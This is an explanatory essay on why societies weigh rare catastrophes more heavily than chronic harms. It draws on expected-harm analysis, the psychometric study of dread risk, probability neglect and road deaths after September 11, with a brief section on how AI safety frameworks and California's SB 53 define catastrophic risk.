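# Dread and the Priority Given to Rare Catastrophes over Chronic Harms, from Nuclear Power to AI

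## How a rare catastrophe can be compared with a steady loss of life

People and governments often react more strongly to an event that could kill many people at once than to a cause of death that kills as many or more, a few at a time. Psychologists, economists, engineers and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether this reaction is a mistake. The disagreement matters because money that a government spends on preventing reactor accidents or terrorist attacks cannot also go to cleaner air or safer roads. Governments now face a similar choice in regulating artificial intelligence (AI).

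A rare catastrophe is a low-probability event that harms very many people at once, such as a pandemic, an earthquake or a terrorist attack. A chronic harm, such as diabetes, air pollution or car accidents, continually harms small numbers of people, and its toll is large only in total. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) call the first a "dread risk" and the second a "continuous risk". They illustrate the difference with two hazards that each kill 100 people, one all at once and the other at a rate of 10 people a year for ten years. Actual hazards are harder to compare because a rare catastrophe may never happen, so the comparison has to include its probability.

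### Expected harm

The usual way of doing so is to calculate expected harm: multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability, then add up the results. For losses x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Suppose a warehouse has a 10% chance this year of a fire that kills two people and a 1% chance of an explosion that kills thirty. Its expected harm is 0.1 × 2 + 0.01 × 30, or half a death a year. "Expected" here means the average number of deaths per warehouse per year, taken over a very large number of years or warehouses of the same kind.

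Mathematicians have calculated such averages since the 17th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), but the practice of calling the average itself "the risk" entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 assessment of nuclear accidents. This is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and some analysts accept no other. Expected harm is appealing because it puts a dangerous road junction and a dam that might burst on the same scale, so a government with a limited budget can ask where its money would save the most lives.

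### Two hazards with the same average

Hazard A kills 10 people every year. Hazard B has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected harm of 10 deaths a year (1 × 10 for A and 0.01 × 1,000 for B), but living with them would be very different, as the table shows. The table assumes that B's chance stays at 1% and that one year doesn't affect the next.

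| Period | Deaths from A | Average deaths from B | Chance that B kills nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 years | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| 50 years | 500 | 500 | 61% |
| 100 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 300 years | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5% |

Most people who lived beside hazard B for ten years would see no deaths from it. Over a century, the chance of exactly one disaster is about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. The average of 10 deaths a year is still correct, but no single year has 10 deaths, because B kills either nobody or a thousand people.

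Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the phrase "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare, large loss with a frequent, small one, and they thought these were plainly different. They proposed to keep probability and consequence separate by drawing a curve, with the size of the loss on the horizontal axis and the chance of a loss at least that large on the vertical axis. The curve for hazard A stays at 100% up to 10 deaths and then drops to zero. The curve for hazard B stays at 1% up to 1,000 deaths and then drops to zero. The area under each curve is the expected harm, which is 10 deaths for both hazards, so a report that gives only the expected harm leaves out the difference between the curves.

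Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* defines "more catastrophic" in a way that goes back to work by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney in 1980. If (p, k) is a probability p of k deaths, then (p, k) is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) when the expected deaths are equal (pk = p′k′) and k is greater than k′. Hazard B, (0.01, 1,000), is therefore more catastrophic than hazard A, (1, 10), and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Keeney held the expected deaths equal to isolate the effect of concentrating the deaths. If they differed, someone who preferred one hazard to the other might simply be choosing the lower expected toll. The definition leaves open whether B is worse than A.

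### Belief, value and fact

People could reasonably disagree about which hazard is worse. One resident of a town might dread hazard B because a thousand deaths in a day would destroy the town. Another might gladly accept B in place of A, because A will certainly kill 100 people in the next ten years and B will very probably kill none.

Suppose the town is willing to pay $10 million a year to be rid of hazard A and $20 million a year to be rid of hazard B. At least three different things could lie behind the higher figure:

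- *Belief.* The residents think B has a 2% chance of striking each year. On that belief its expected harm is 20 deaths a year, and paying double makes sense. But the belief is false.
- *Value.* They know the chance is 1%, and they hold that each death in a mass disaster should count for two.
- *Fact.* They know the chance is 1% and count every death equally, but they also know that B would destroy the only hospital in the region, and that another thousand people would die afterwards for want of treatment. The full toll would be 2,000, and the expected harm 20 deaths a year.

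The payment is the same in each case, so it cannot by itself show which explanation is right. Much of the argument over rare catastrophes comes from people who see the strong reaction and assume they know its cause.

People may greatly overestimate the chance of B after watching a disaster on the news, or treat it as zero after living near the hazard for forty quiet years. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues for precaution partly on the ground that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. A less obvious mistake is to know the probability but not use it. For example, someone may be able to recite the figure of 1% and yet be willing to pay just as much if it were 0.01%.

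The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes pessimism, which concerns beliefs, from caution, which concerns choices. A pessimist gives bad outcomes a higher probability than the evidence supports. A cautious person may have every probability right and still choose the option that makes the worst outcome least likely, even if the average outcome is somewhat worse. In the town, the residents who believed in the 2% chance were pessimists, while those who counted each disaster death twice were closer to being cautious.

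Their view is a form of catastrophe aversion, the value judgment that many deaths in one event are worse than the same number in separate events. Rheinberger and Treich's *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* describes it in terms of the spread of losses. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the less spread-out of two distributions with the same average, and so prefers A to B. This preference conflicts with expected utility maximization, a standard rule of decision theory under which one weights the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the best total. If every death counts equally and deaths simply add up, A and B tie. The rule can even require the option with the larger possible disaster. An example in the same encyclopedia entry compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005,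 so the rule forbids preferring the risk to the single person, although many people would find that preference sensible.

Values can also count against hazard A. Many people think it fairer to spread a risk widely than to concentrate it on one person. They would rather expose a hundred people to a 1% chance of death each than one person to a 90% chance, even though the expected deaths are slightly higher (1 rather than 0.9). If A's ten victims came every year from one small group of workers, while B threatened everyone in a large city equally, this concern for fairness would make A the worse hazard.

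The hospital is one of the facts that a count of immediate deaths leaves out, convenient as that count is. Stefánsson notes that some losses destabilize the social or natural order more than others do, which is often what makes them catastrophic. The average of ten deaths a year is also less certain for B than for A. The town can check A's deaths against its own records, but B's 1% has to come from a model or from the experience of other places. Kaplan and Garrick thought that even their curve was too simple for this reason, and that a full description of a risk needs a family of curves to show how unsure the analysts are. Other facts can make A look worse. It might injure a hundred people for each one it kills, and a comparison of deaths would leave out those injuries.

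### Why only a mistaken belief is a bias

Although people use "bias" for almost any leaning, in the strict sense it means a systematic error. Judgments are biased in this sense if they miss in a consistent direction when checked against a standard that does not depend on the judge's values. Random mistakes that cancel out do not count. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, used the word this way for people's estimates of how often various causes kill, because the estimates could be compared with objective frequencies. The residents who put hazard B at 2% are biased if people in their position regularly guess too high.

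No such standard exists for judging the residents who count a disaster death twice, because a register of deaths records how many people died and of what, not how much each death ought to matter. Their view may still be wrong. Stefánsson cites a proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson that aversion to catastrophe, if a catastrophe is any outcome worse than some fixed threshold, violates principles of rational choice that are weaker than expected utility theory. Anyone who accepts those principles has good reason to give up the aversion, but some people may be surer of the aversion than of the principles. Philosophers have used the same sort of conflict to criticize expected utility theory. More mortality data would not settle the disagreement, and calling one side biased would not address the arguments.

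As for the hospital, residents who take it into account are making no error at all, and a planner who left it out would be making one. (If the hospital were in fact quite safe, their fear for it would be a false belief about the size of the loss, and it would belong with the false beliefs about probability.)

Bodemer and colleagues observe that researchers often call the stronger reaction to rare catastrophes a bias, arguing that a chronic harm with the same number of fatalities should seem just as dreadful. They reject this view. The argument for bias is incomplete, because equal deaths call for equal dread only if deaths are the whole of the harm and their distribution does not matter. Someone who wants to show a bias has to defend both conditions, the first a factual claim and the second a value judgment, or show directly that people have the probabilities wrong.

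### One loss or many

The comparison also depends on what counts as a single loss. Peterson defines a catastrophe as any outcome worse than a certain threshold, so applying his definition requires deciding where one outcome stops and the next begins. In Stefánsson's example, a higher speed limit leads to 155 additional road deaths over four months. Because all of them follow from one decision, it is natural to treat them as one outcome, and perhaps as a catastrophe. If the same 155 people had died in accidents with no common cause, most observers would see many small outcomes and no catastrophe. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner defined a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before. Hazard A could never meet that definition, even after killing a hundred thousand people.

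Definitions of this kind now have consequences for AI. The companies that build the most advanced models publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model reaches set thresholds. These frameworks and some laws count a harm only if it is very large, and sometimes only if it comes from one event. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers capabilities that create new risks of "severe harm". The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's law on frontier AI, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An AI system that killed ten people a year in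 separate accidents would never meet that definition, however long it stayed in use. A 1% yearly chance of a thousand deaths in one incident could meet it, if the law lists that kind of incident. The people who wrote these rules may have overestimated the chance of a catastrophe, they may care more about deaths that come together, or they may have seen something about AI catastrophes that an average leaves out. Working out which explanation is right is harder than it was for the town because, as Stefánsson points out, nobody has precise probabilities for the risks from AI. The question is whether the focus on very large, sudden harms is a defensible judgment or a known bias that leads developers and legislators to undercount the harm that accumulates.

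## Dread and the unknown: how psychologists measure perceived risk

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used historical records to estimate how much risk the public will accept for a given benefit. He assumed that society had already reached a nearly optimal balance between the two by trial and error, so figures for existing industries and activities would show what people found acceptable. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people will accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that people tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, as from an involuntary hazard that brings the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

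Starr's assumption was open to doubt, since people put up with many risks they would rather not run. His division between voluntary and involuntary risks also fitted some cases badly. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) gives the example of sailing one's own boat, which would count as voluntary, and travelling on a car ferry, which would count as involuntary although nobody forces the passengers aboard.

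In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly about risk, using a long questionnaire. The 76 respondents were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and their spouses. The study's approach, which psychologists call the psychometric paradigm, has shaped research on perceived risk ever since.

### How the method works

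Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, and kept as close to the original questionnaire as they could. The questionnaire listed 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, smoking, nuclear power, bicycles and vaccinations. One group of participants ranked them by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant "twenty times as risky". A second group did the same for benefits.

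Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable at its current level and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to become. According to the instructions, an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as legislation, so the answers also measure how much people want the government to intervene.

The participants next rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
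- whether death comes at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- how far skill or care can prevent death
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or have a gut reaction of dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers averaged the ratings over all participants. On the scale from killing people one at a time to killing many at once, for example, nuclear power averaged 5.97 and bicycles 2.33.

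Nine averages for each of 30 hazards are hard to take in, and many of them overlap. Hazards that people rate as involuntary also tend to get high ratings for being uncontrollable. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such overlaps. Suppose a school examines its pupils in nine subjects and finds that those who do well in algebra also do well in geometry and physics, while those who do well in French also do well in Spanish and Latin. Two numbers for each pupil, one for mathematics and one for languages, might then reproduce most of the nine marks. With hazards in place of pupils and qualities in place of subjects, the calculation looks for two scores per hazard such that, in standardized units,

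rating of a hazard on a quality ≈ a × (first score) + b × (second score)

Each quality has its own a and b, called its "loadings", which lie between −1 and 1 and are the same for every hazard. A loading near 1 means that the quality rises and falls almost exactly with the score on that factor, and a loading near 0 means that the two are barely related. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that quality that the factor accounts for. Researchers name the factors themselves after looking at which qualities load heavily on each.

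The table gives the loadings Fox-Glassman and Weber found, with some signs reversed so that a positive number always corresponds to the quality as worded.

| Quality | Loading on the unknown factor | Loading on the dread factor |
|---|---|---|
| Dreaded | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Kills many at once | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Likely to be fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 |
| Involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
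| New | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Delayed | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to science | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The unknown factor covers hazards that are new, slow to act and poorly understood, and the dread factor covers those that are uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Involuntariness is associated about equally with both. Together, the two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the averaged ratings.

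The two factors were less distinct in 1978. The first accounted for 59% of the variation and the second for 21%, and dread and the potential to kill many people at once loaded on both. Slovic and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they later studied more hazards and qualities. The best-known version, in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), covers 81 hazards and 18 qualities. Its dread factor also includes an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and its unknown factor includes harm that people cannot observe. Several studies have found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

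Each hazard's two scores determine its position on a map. According to Slovic and colleagues, nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology score high on both factors. Nerve gas, dams and commercial aviation are dreaded but familiar. Microwave ovens and water chlorination are unfamiliar but arouse little dread. Bicycles, power mowers and cars score low on both factors.

The last step is to compare the map with the judgments of risk. Among lay people, the dread factor matters most. The higher a hazard scores on it, the riskier they judge it, the more they want its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favor. The unknown factor is harder to interpret. In the 2013 data, perceived risk rose with the dread factor but fell by about the same amount with the unknown factor, because people gave high risk ratings to familiar dangers such as smoking, handguns and police work. Yet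 when Fox-Glassman and Weber analyzed the nine qualities separately, they found that people judged newer hazards riskier, other things being equal. With only 30 hazards and so much overlap between the qualities, neither result is very secure.

### What lay people and experts mean by risk

In the late 1970s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked 95 lay people and 15 professional risk assessors to rate the risk of the same 30 hazards. The lay people were members of the League of Women Voters, college students and members of the Active Club, a business and professional group. *Rating the Risks* presented the results in 1979, and Slovic reprinted the rankings in 1987. In this selection, 1 is the riskiest and 30 the safest.

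| Activity or technology | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

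The gap between the experts and the public was widest for nuclear power, though the business group was much less worried about it than the other lay groups. The experts and the public nearly agreed about cars and smoking.

Lay people seem to have had something besides annual deaths in mind when they judged risk. To test whether they simply didn't know how many deaths each hazard causes, the researchers collected the best technical estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' risk scores followed these figures so closely that "risk" seemed to mean annual deaths to them, while the lay scores followed the figures only moderately. But when the researchers asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, their answers were somewhat closer to the technical figures than their risk scores were. In Sweden, Sjöberg found in *Risk perception and credibility* that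 the public's average estimates of death rates matched the true values in order and in size, except for heart attacks, which people greatly underestimated. Individual answers varied enormously, so the averages were more accurate than a typical person's estimates.

The perceived risk of nuclear power came largely from the chance of a disaster. League members and students estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year of any hazard on the list, yet they rated its risk the highest. The researchers also asked how many more people would die in a disastrous year. Answers from almost 40% of the respondents implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and answers from over a quarter implied 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in the next year. That figure leaves out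 later cancer deaths, so the comparison is a little unfair to the public, but a toll of 100,000 was still far above what the engineers thought likely.

Nuclear power thus ranked high for at least two reasons. People gave weight to the size of a possible disaster, and many also thought the disaster would be much larger than the technical estimate.

Sjöberg doubts that the experts' column means much, because the 15 assessors judged everything from power mowers to contraceptives, and nobody is an expert on all of those. When Sjöberg and colleagues studied specialists in particular fields, they found that their judgments had much the same structure as the public's. Nuclear engineers rated the risk of nuclear power far lower than the public did, but agreed with the public about radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Food specialists likewise rated some food risks low but agreed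 with the public about those outside their responsibility. Experts may therefore play down the risks they manage. They may also know more about those risks, and comparing ratings cannot separate the two explanations.

### Whether the findings last

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the order of the hazards by judged risk changed little between 1978 and 2013. The rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were at the top, and food coloring was at the bottom. Nuclear power had become much more familiar, falling from an extreme position on the unknown factor to tenth of the 30 hazards, but it was still among the most dreaded.

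In 1978, the higher people judged a risk to be, the more they wanted it reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. People rated handguns the highest risk, yet on average they judged that risk acceptable at its current level. The new sample was small and differed from the old one, so these results don't prove that attitudes changed, but they do suggest that people don't always want regulation for the risks they consider high.

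In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) ran a larger replication with 382 people and 24 activities, and added current concerns such as global warming and fake news. The two factors appeared again in the averaged ratings, but had only modest support in individuals' ratings.

### Averages and individuals

The oldest technical objection to the method is that it predicts average ratings much better than individual ones. Suppose that 100 people rate nuclear power and bicycles for dread and for risk. Some are careless, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some have unusual opinions. Averaging removes most of that scatter and leaves the broad contrast between reactors and bicycles, so dread seems to predict perceived risk very well, even though it may predict any one person's ratings poorly. *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) reports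 that the model explains about 20% of the variation in the raw data, compared with 60% or more in earlier analyses of averages.

Slovic and colleagues, who originated the method, went back to the ratings of their 95 lay people and calculated, for each hazard separately, whether those who rated it as more catastrophic also judged it riskier. The average correlation was only 0.11. Ratings of dread had a correlation of at least 0.20 with judged risk for just 13 of the 30 hazards, while ratings of the likelihood of death did for 22. They pointed out that a correlation can appear only if people's ratings differ. If everybody agrees that bicycles cannot cause a catastrophe, that rating cannot explain why some people think bicycles are riskier than others do. A study by Gardner and others had avoided this problem by recruiting 367 people with very different views of nuclear power, from members of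 the Sierra Club, an environmental organization, to nuclear engineers. It found many of the same relationships as the studies that used averaged ratings.

Most of the critics had both stopped averaging and switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. Asking why Anna thinks reactors are riskier than bicycles is different from asking why she thinks reactors are riskier than her neighbor does. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007), a study of residents of Santiago, Chile, separated the effects of the two changes and found that each reduced the model's explanatory power by a similar amount. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), concluded that factors of this kind explain differences between individuals better than researchers had thought.

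Sjöberg's 20% figure is therefore a serious problem for anyone trying to predict which citizens will oppose a reactor. It is less of a problem for the claim that matters for rare catastrophes, that a society as a whole worries more about some hazards than their yearly deaths would suggest. Averages are a fair summary of that collective worry, though they don't describe how each person thinks.

Another weakness is that participants can rate only the qualities researchers put on the list. When the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky instead asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, the answers produced a different map. People judged homicide to be much like war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual qualities were very different from theirs. Sjöberg argues that the standard list left out an important quality, which he calls "tampering with nature". In some of his data,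 it explained what dread had seemed to explain.

### Emotion or severity

The questionnaire provides little evidence that fear drives people's judgments of risk, though the name "dread factor" suggests it does. Much of the case for calling those judgments irrational depends on this idea. Only one of the nine scales mentions feelings, and it asks whether the risk is one that "people" dread, which someone could answer quite calmly. The other qualities that load heavily on the factor describe the hazard. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg concludes that researchers have never measured dread properly. He also thinks people probably dread a technology because they already believe it is dangerous. A correlation between dread and perceived risk can't show which came first.

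Griffiths (2015), in *Judging dread*, tested the role of emotion by giving 1,838 people in 28 countries either a neutral or an emotional version of the dread questions. The emotional wording mainly changed answers about personal control and free choice, whereas it should have changed answers to all the questions if the dread factor measured emotion. Judgments of how severe the consequences would be hardly changed, and these contributed most to predicting how bad people thought the risk was. Griffiths concluded that the dread factor is mostly an unemotional measure of severity, and that emotion enters through a separate factor of control and choice.

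*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) was not designed to test emotion, but it found a similar division in American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences grouped together for all four subjects, as did the two questions about what the public and scientists know. For two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. This may be one reason earlier studies disagreed about where those two qualities belong.

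Emotion may still play a part in these judgments. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found that individuals who judged an activity riskier also tended strongly to judge it less beneficial, a pattern that averaged data had hidden. One explanation is that a general good or bad feeling about the activity influences both judgments. In a 2000 experiment, Finucane and others found that raising a technology's apparent risk made people rate its benefits lower, and that raising its apparent benefits made them think it safer. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, by Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, repeated and extended that experiment. Such a feeling would explain these effects, but so would a belief that good technologies are usually safe.

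If the dread factor mostly measures severity, then a high score is largely a judgment that an accident would be very bad. Evidence can confirm or correct that judgment. But a severity score does not reflect how likely the accident is, so people who relied on it alone would react the same way to a likely disaster and a very unlikely one.

### Values, errors or cultural commitments

Slovic has argued since the 1980s that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do. They care whether a risk is fair, whether they chose it and whether it threatens future generations, and a count of deaths leaves all of this out. Slovic and colleagues call the choice of a definition of risk a political act, since scientists have no special insight into what society should value. They describe an index that Fischhoff and two other researchers designed for comparing ways of producing energy:

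R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the amount of one kind of harm, and each w is the weight society gives it. The harms included deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness and injury, and the scores for dread and the unknown. Which technology ranked as riskiest depended on the weights, and the designers thought the public should debate the weights openly.

Such an index can count a false belief as a value. If people dread reactors because they expect an accident to kill 100,000 when the true figure is a few thousand, giving dread a positive weight builds their mistake into policy. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, argued more broadly that public misperception, the laws Congress passes in response and the technical uncertainties of risk assessment reinforce one another, so that the government spends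 huge sums on tiny risks and neglects larger ones. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants, with some protection from political pressure, set priorities across agencies.

Cass Sunstein, who also argues for precaution against catastrophes, takes a similar view of public error in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts that people may reasonably care about more than the number of deaths. But he thinks many disagreements between the public and experts come from factual mistakes, such as judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. In his view, a democracy should respond to its citizens' values without adopting their mistakes. He therefore wants regulators to set out the costs and benefits of each rule, as a check on both panic and neglect.

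Other critics thought the whole debate paid too little attention to society. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that social life determines which dangers a group fears, and that psychometric studies ignore this. In the same year, Otway and Thomas called the research a tool in a dispute that was really about the legitimacy of institutions and the fair distribution of hazards. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the cultural argument with Slovic and two other colleagues in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book. Their survey of about 1,800 Americans found that people with egalitarian and communitarian outlooks worried more about environmental dangers, while people who favored hierarchy and individual freedom worried less. They argued that a person who fears nuclear power is partly expressing a view about big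 industry and the kind of society it supports, so experts who dismiss the fear as a miscalculation are taking sides in a political disagreement without admitting it.

How much culture explains is uncertain. Sjöberg found that Douglas and Wildavsky's theory explained at most 5–10% of the variation in perceived risk, less than the psychometric model, although Kahan and colleagues measured outlook differently. Kahan and colleagues' account gives a government less reason to defer to the public than Slovic's earlier one did, because a law based on one group's fears would impose that group's outlook on everyone else.

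Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that culture is one way people come to hold false beliefs, so culture and error are not competing explanations. Someone may doubt that a pesticide causes cancer because her friends all distrust environmentalists. Her loyalty to them may be admirable, but it has no bearing on whether the pesticide causes cancer.

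## Probability neglect: terrorism and road deaths

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotions make this neglect worse, and that it explains much of the disagreement between experts and the public over nuclear power and terrorism.

Suppose two passengers, Maria and David, refuse to board a plane, and the chance of a hijacking is one in ten million. Maria thinks the chance is one in a thousand, and would board if someone convinced her of the true figure. David knows the true figure, but would refuse just as firmly if it were one in a thousand or one in a billion. Only David is neglecting probability, so better statistics would not change his decision.

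Vivid news can make hijackings seem common because examples come to mind easily, an effect of the availability heuristic. It can also fix people's attention on the disaster so firmly that they stop thinking about the odds. Sunstein concedes that these two mistakes are usually hard to tell apart in everyday life, but researchers can separate them in an experiment by stating the probability, changing it and seeing whether people react differently.

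### Experiments with shocks, kisses and arsenic

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine taking part in an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Other participants imagined a chance of losing $20. The median answers, as Sunstein reports them, were:

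| Outcome to avoid | Payment at a 1% chance | Payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, an increase of only 43% for a risk 99 times as high. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, then by expected harm, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents, and people offered 70 times that. Their payments to avoid losing $20 rose eighteenfold over the same increase in risk, which was much closer to proportional, though not exactly so.

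Another experiment, about hope, asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When either prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but 70% did when the chance of getting it was only 1%. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction. In their study, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. They did not repeat the shock experiment, but their result weakens the claim that emotion makes people ignore the odds.

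In *A shocking experiment*, people chose between lotteries that could give them real electric shocks, and they weighted the probabilities much as people do when money is at stake. The original result was that people give little weight to the probability of a shock, and *Valuing Money and Things* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on emotion. Anyone can work out 1% of $20, but it is hard to say what 1% of a shock would be, so people may judge by how bad the shock is instead.

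In his own test, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description and others a gruesome one. With the plain description, the average payment rose from $71 for a risk of one in a million to $194 for a risk of one in 100,000. With the gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241. The increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) later found a stronger effect, in which payments to remove a vividly described arsenic risk did not change when the risk was ten times as high.

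People also handle small probabilities badly when little emotion is involved. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay about the same insurance premium against a risk of one in 100,000 as against one in ten million. The evidence that people use small probabilities poorly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that fear is the reason. A government deciding how far to follow public demand may not need to know the reason, since people who react the same way to both risks will demand the same protection from each.

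In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein argued that terrorists exploit probability neglect, because the fear they cause can far exceed the harm they are likely to do. He cited a study by Eric Johnson and colleagues, published before the 2001 attacks, in which people offered more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered every cause of loss. The broader policy pays out for terrorism too, so no belief about the probability of an attack could make the narrower one worth more.

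### Flying and driving after September 11, 2001

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer looked for the same kind of reaction in real behavior. He suspected that after terrorists crashed four airliners in the United States on September 11, 2001, some Americans drove rather than flew, and that some of them died on the road as a result. He tested this on the last three months of 2001 in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), and extended the test to a full year in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006).

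The argument depends on how much more dangerous driving is than flying. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. Driving the whole way, roughly 3,000 miles, would therefore be about 250 times as dangerous as flying.

Gigerenzer's inference has three steps. The first, that Americans flew less, is well documented. Airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. The second is that Americans drove more. Nobody recorded how many people drove to avoid flying, so Gigerenzer used total mileage, and looked especially at rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance traffic.

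| Period | Change in miles driven from a year earlier, all roads | Change on rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The jump in traffic on rural interstates in late 2001 is consistent with travelers switching from planes to cars. The later figures fit less well. From April 2002, traffic grew more slowly on rural interstates than on roads in general. Gigerenzer describes traffic as returning to normal after a year, but the last row compares that traffic with months when traffic was already unusually heavy, so it had stopped growing without falling back to its earlier path.

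The third step is the increase in deaths. Between 1996 and 2000, the number of fatal crashes in a given month changed little from year to year. In the first eight months of 2001, the monthly average was only nine higher than in those years. Gigerenzer therefore added nine to each month's five-year average to estimate how many fatal crashes there would have been without the attacks. The actual number exceeded this estimate by 317 in the last three months of 2001 and by 1,188 in the first nine months of 2002, or 1,505 in all. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 deaths on the four planes.

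### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have estimated the extra road deaths with different methods.

| Estimate | Period | Extra deaths | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer (2004) | October–December 2001 | 353 | 118 |
| Reanalysis of the same months | October–December 2001 | 1,018 | 339 |
| Gigerenzer (2006) | October 2001–September 2002 | 1,595 | 133 |
| Blalock and colleagues (2009) | Late 2001 | n/a | 327 |

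In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) also estimated that as many as 2,300 people died in total as the effect gradually faded. A library's summary of their work gives slightly different figures, 344 deaths a month and about 2,170 in total.

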